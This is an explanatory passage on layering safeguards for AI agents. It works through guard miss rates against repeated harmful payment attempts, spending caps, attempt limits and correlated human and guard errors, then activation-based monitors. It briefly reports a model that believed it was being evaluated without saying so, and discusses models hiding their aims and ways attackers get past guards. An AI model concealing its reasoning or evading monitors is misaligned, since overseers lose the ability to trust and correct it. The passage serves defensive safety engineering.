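An invented example shows how a guard and a mechanism can complement each other. Suppose an agent tries to make 200 harmful payments of $400 each, and the guard misses 1% of harmful actions. If each attempt has an independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

On average two payments get through, at a cost of $800, but the loss could be much larger, limited only by the account balance. A guard that stops 99% of harmful actions will therefore probably fail against someone who can keep trying.

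Now suppose the payment program, which every payment must pass through, also limits total spending to $500. Then the loss cannot exceed $500, even if the guard approves every payment. The limit has to apply to the total because, with a limit of $500 per payment, 200 payments could add up to $100,000. It also has to cover the combined spending of all agents that can use the account, or a hundred agents could each spend $500. The guard is still worth having, because without it the agent would certainly steal something.

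A mechanism can also limit the number of attempts. Claude Code stops the agent and asks for the user's input after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. With the invented guard, stopping after twenty blocked payments would reduce the chance of theft from 87% to 18%. But if the guard missed 11% of harmful actions, about the rate in the study with the testers, the chance would be 90% even with the stop. The $500 limit would be enforced at either miss rate.

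The 87% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. If the guard always gives the same answer to the same request, 200 identical attempts are no better than one. If the attacker learns from each refusal, later attempts may succeed more often than the first. Misses can also have a common cause, such as the guard's tendency to interpret a user's consent too broadly. A request that gets past one copy of a guard will probably get past every other copy.

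People and guards do not fail independently either. In the study with the testers, people refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the guard missed, but 137 (15%) of the 937 that it blocked. Some commands were apparently harder for both to recognise as dangerous, so adding a person after the guard would have helped less than if their errors had been independent.

A spending limit works well because the payment program can count dollars, and dollars are also a fair measure of the loss. Many other harms have no such measure. A mail program can limit the assistant to ten messages a day, but one message could reveal the owner's illness to an employer, and nobody can undo that disclosure. Engineers can sometimes limit the harm by making an action reversible. If the system keeps old versions of files where the assistant can't reach them, the owner loses only the time needed to restore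 them after a mistaken deletion.

### Monitors based on internal activity

A guard that reads only text depends on what the agent writes and does. Some newer monitors instead use activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. One way to make these readable is in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation h into a description in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone:

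h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the description has to carry information about what the activation represents. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

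Interest in such monitors has grown because the alternatives may be getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. The team considers these monitors useful but not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It sees a growing need for them because models may do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning.

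That seems a sensible place for these monitors, alongside limits that hold even when a monitor is wrong. Better monitors could help most against a model that hides its aims. They would help less with the forged invoice, because a fooled assistant may internally represent the debt as real, and even a perfect reading of its activations would show only that.
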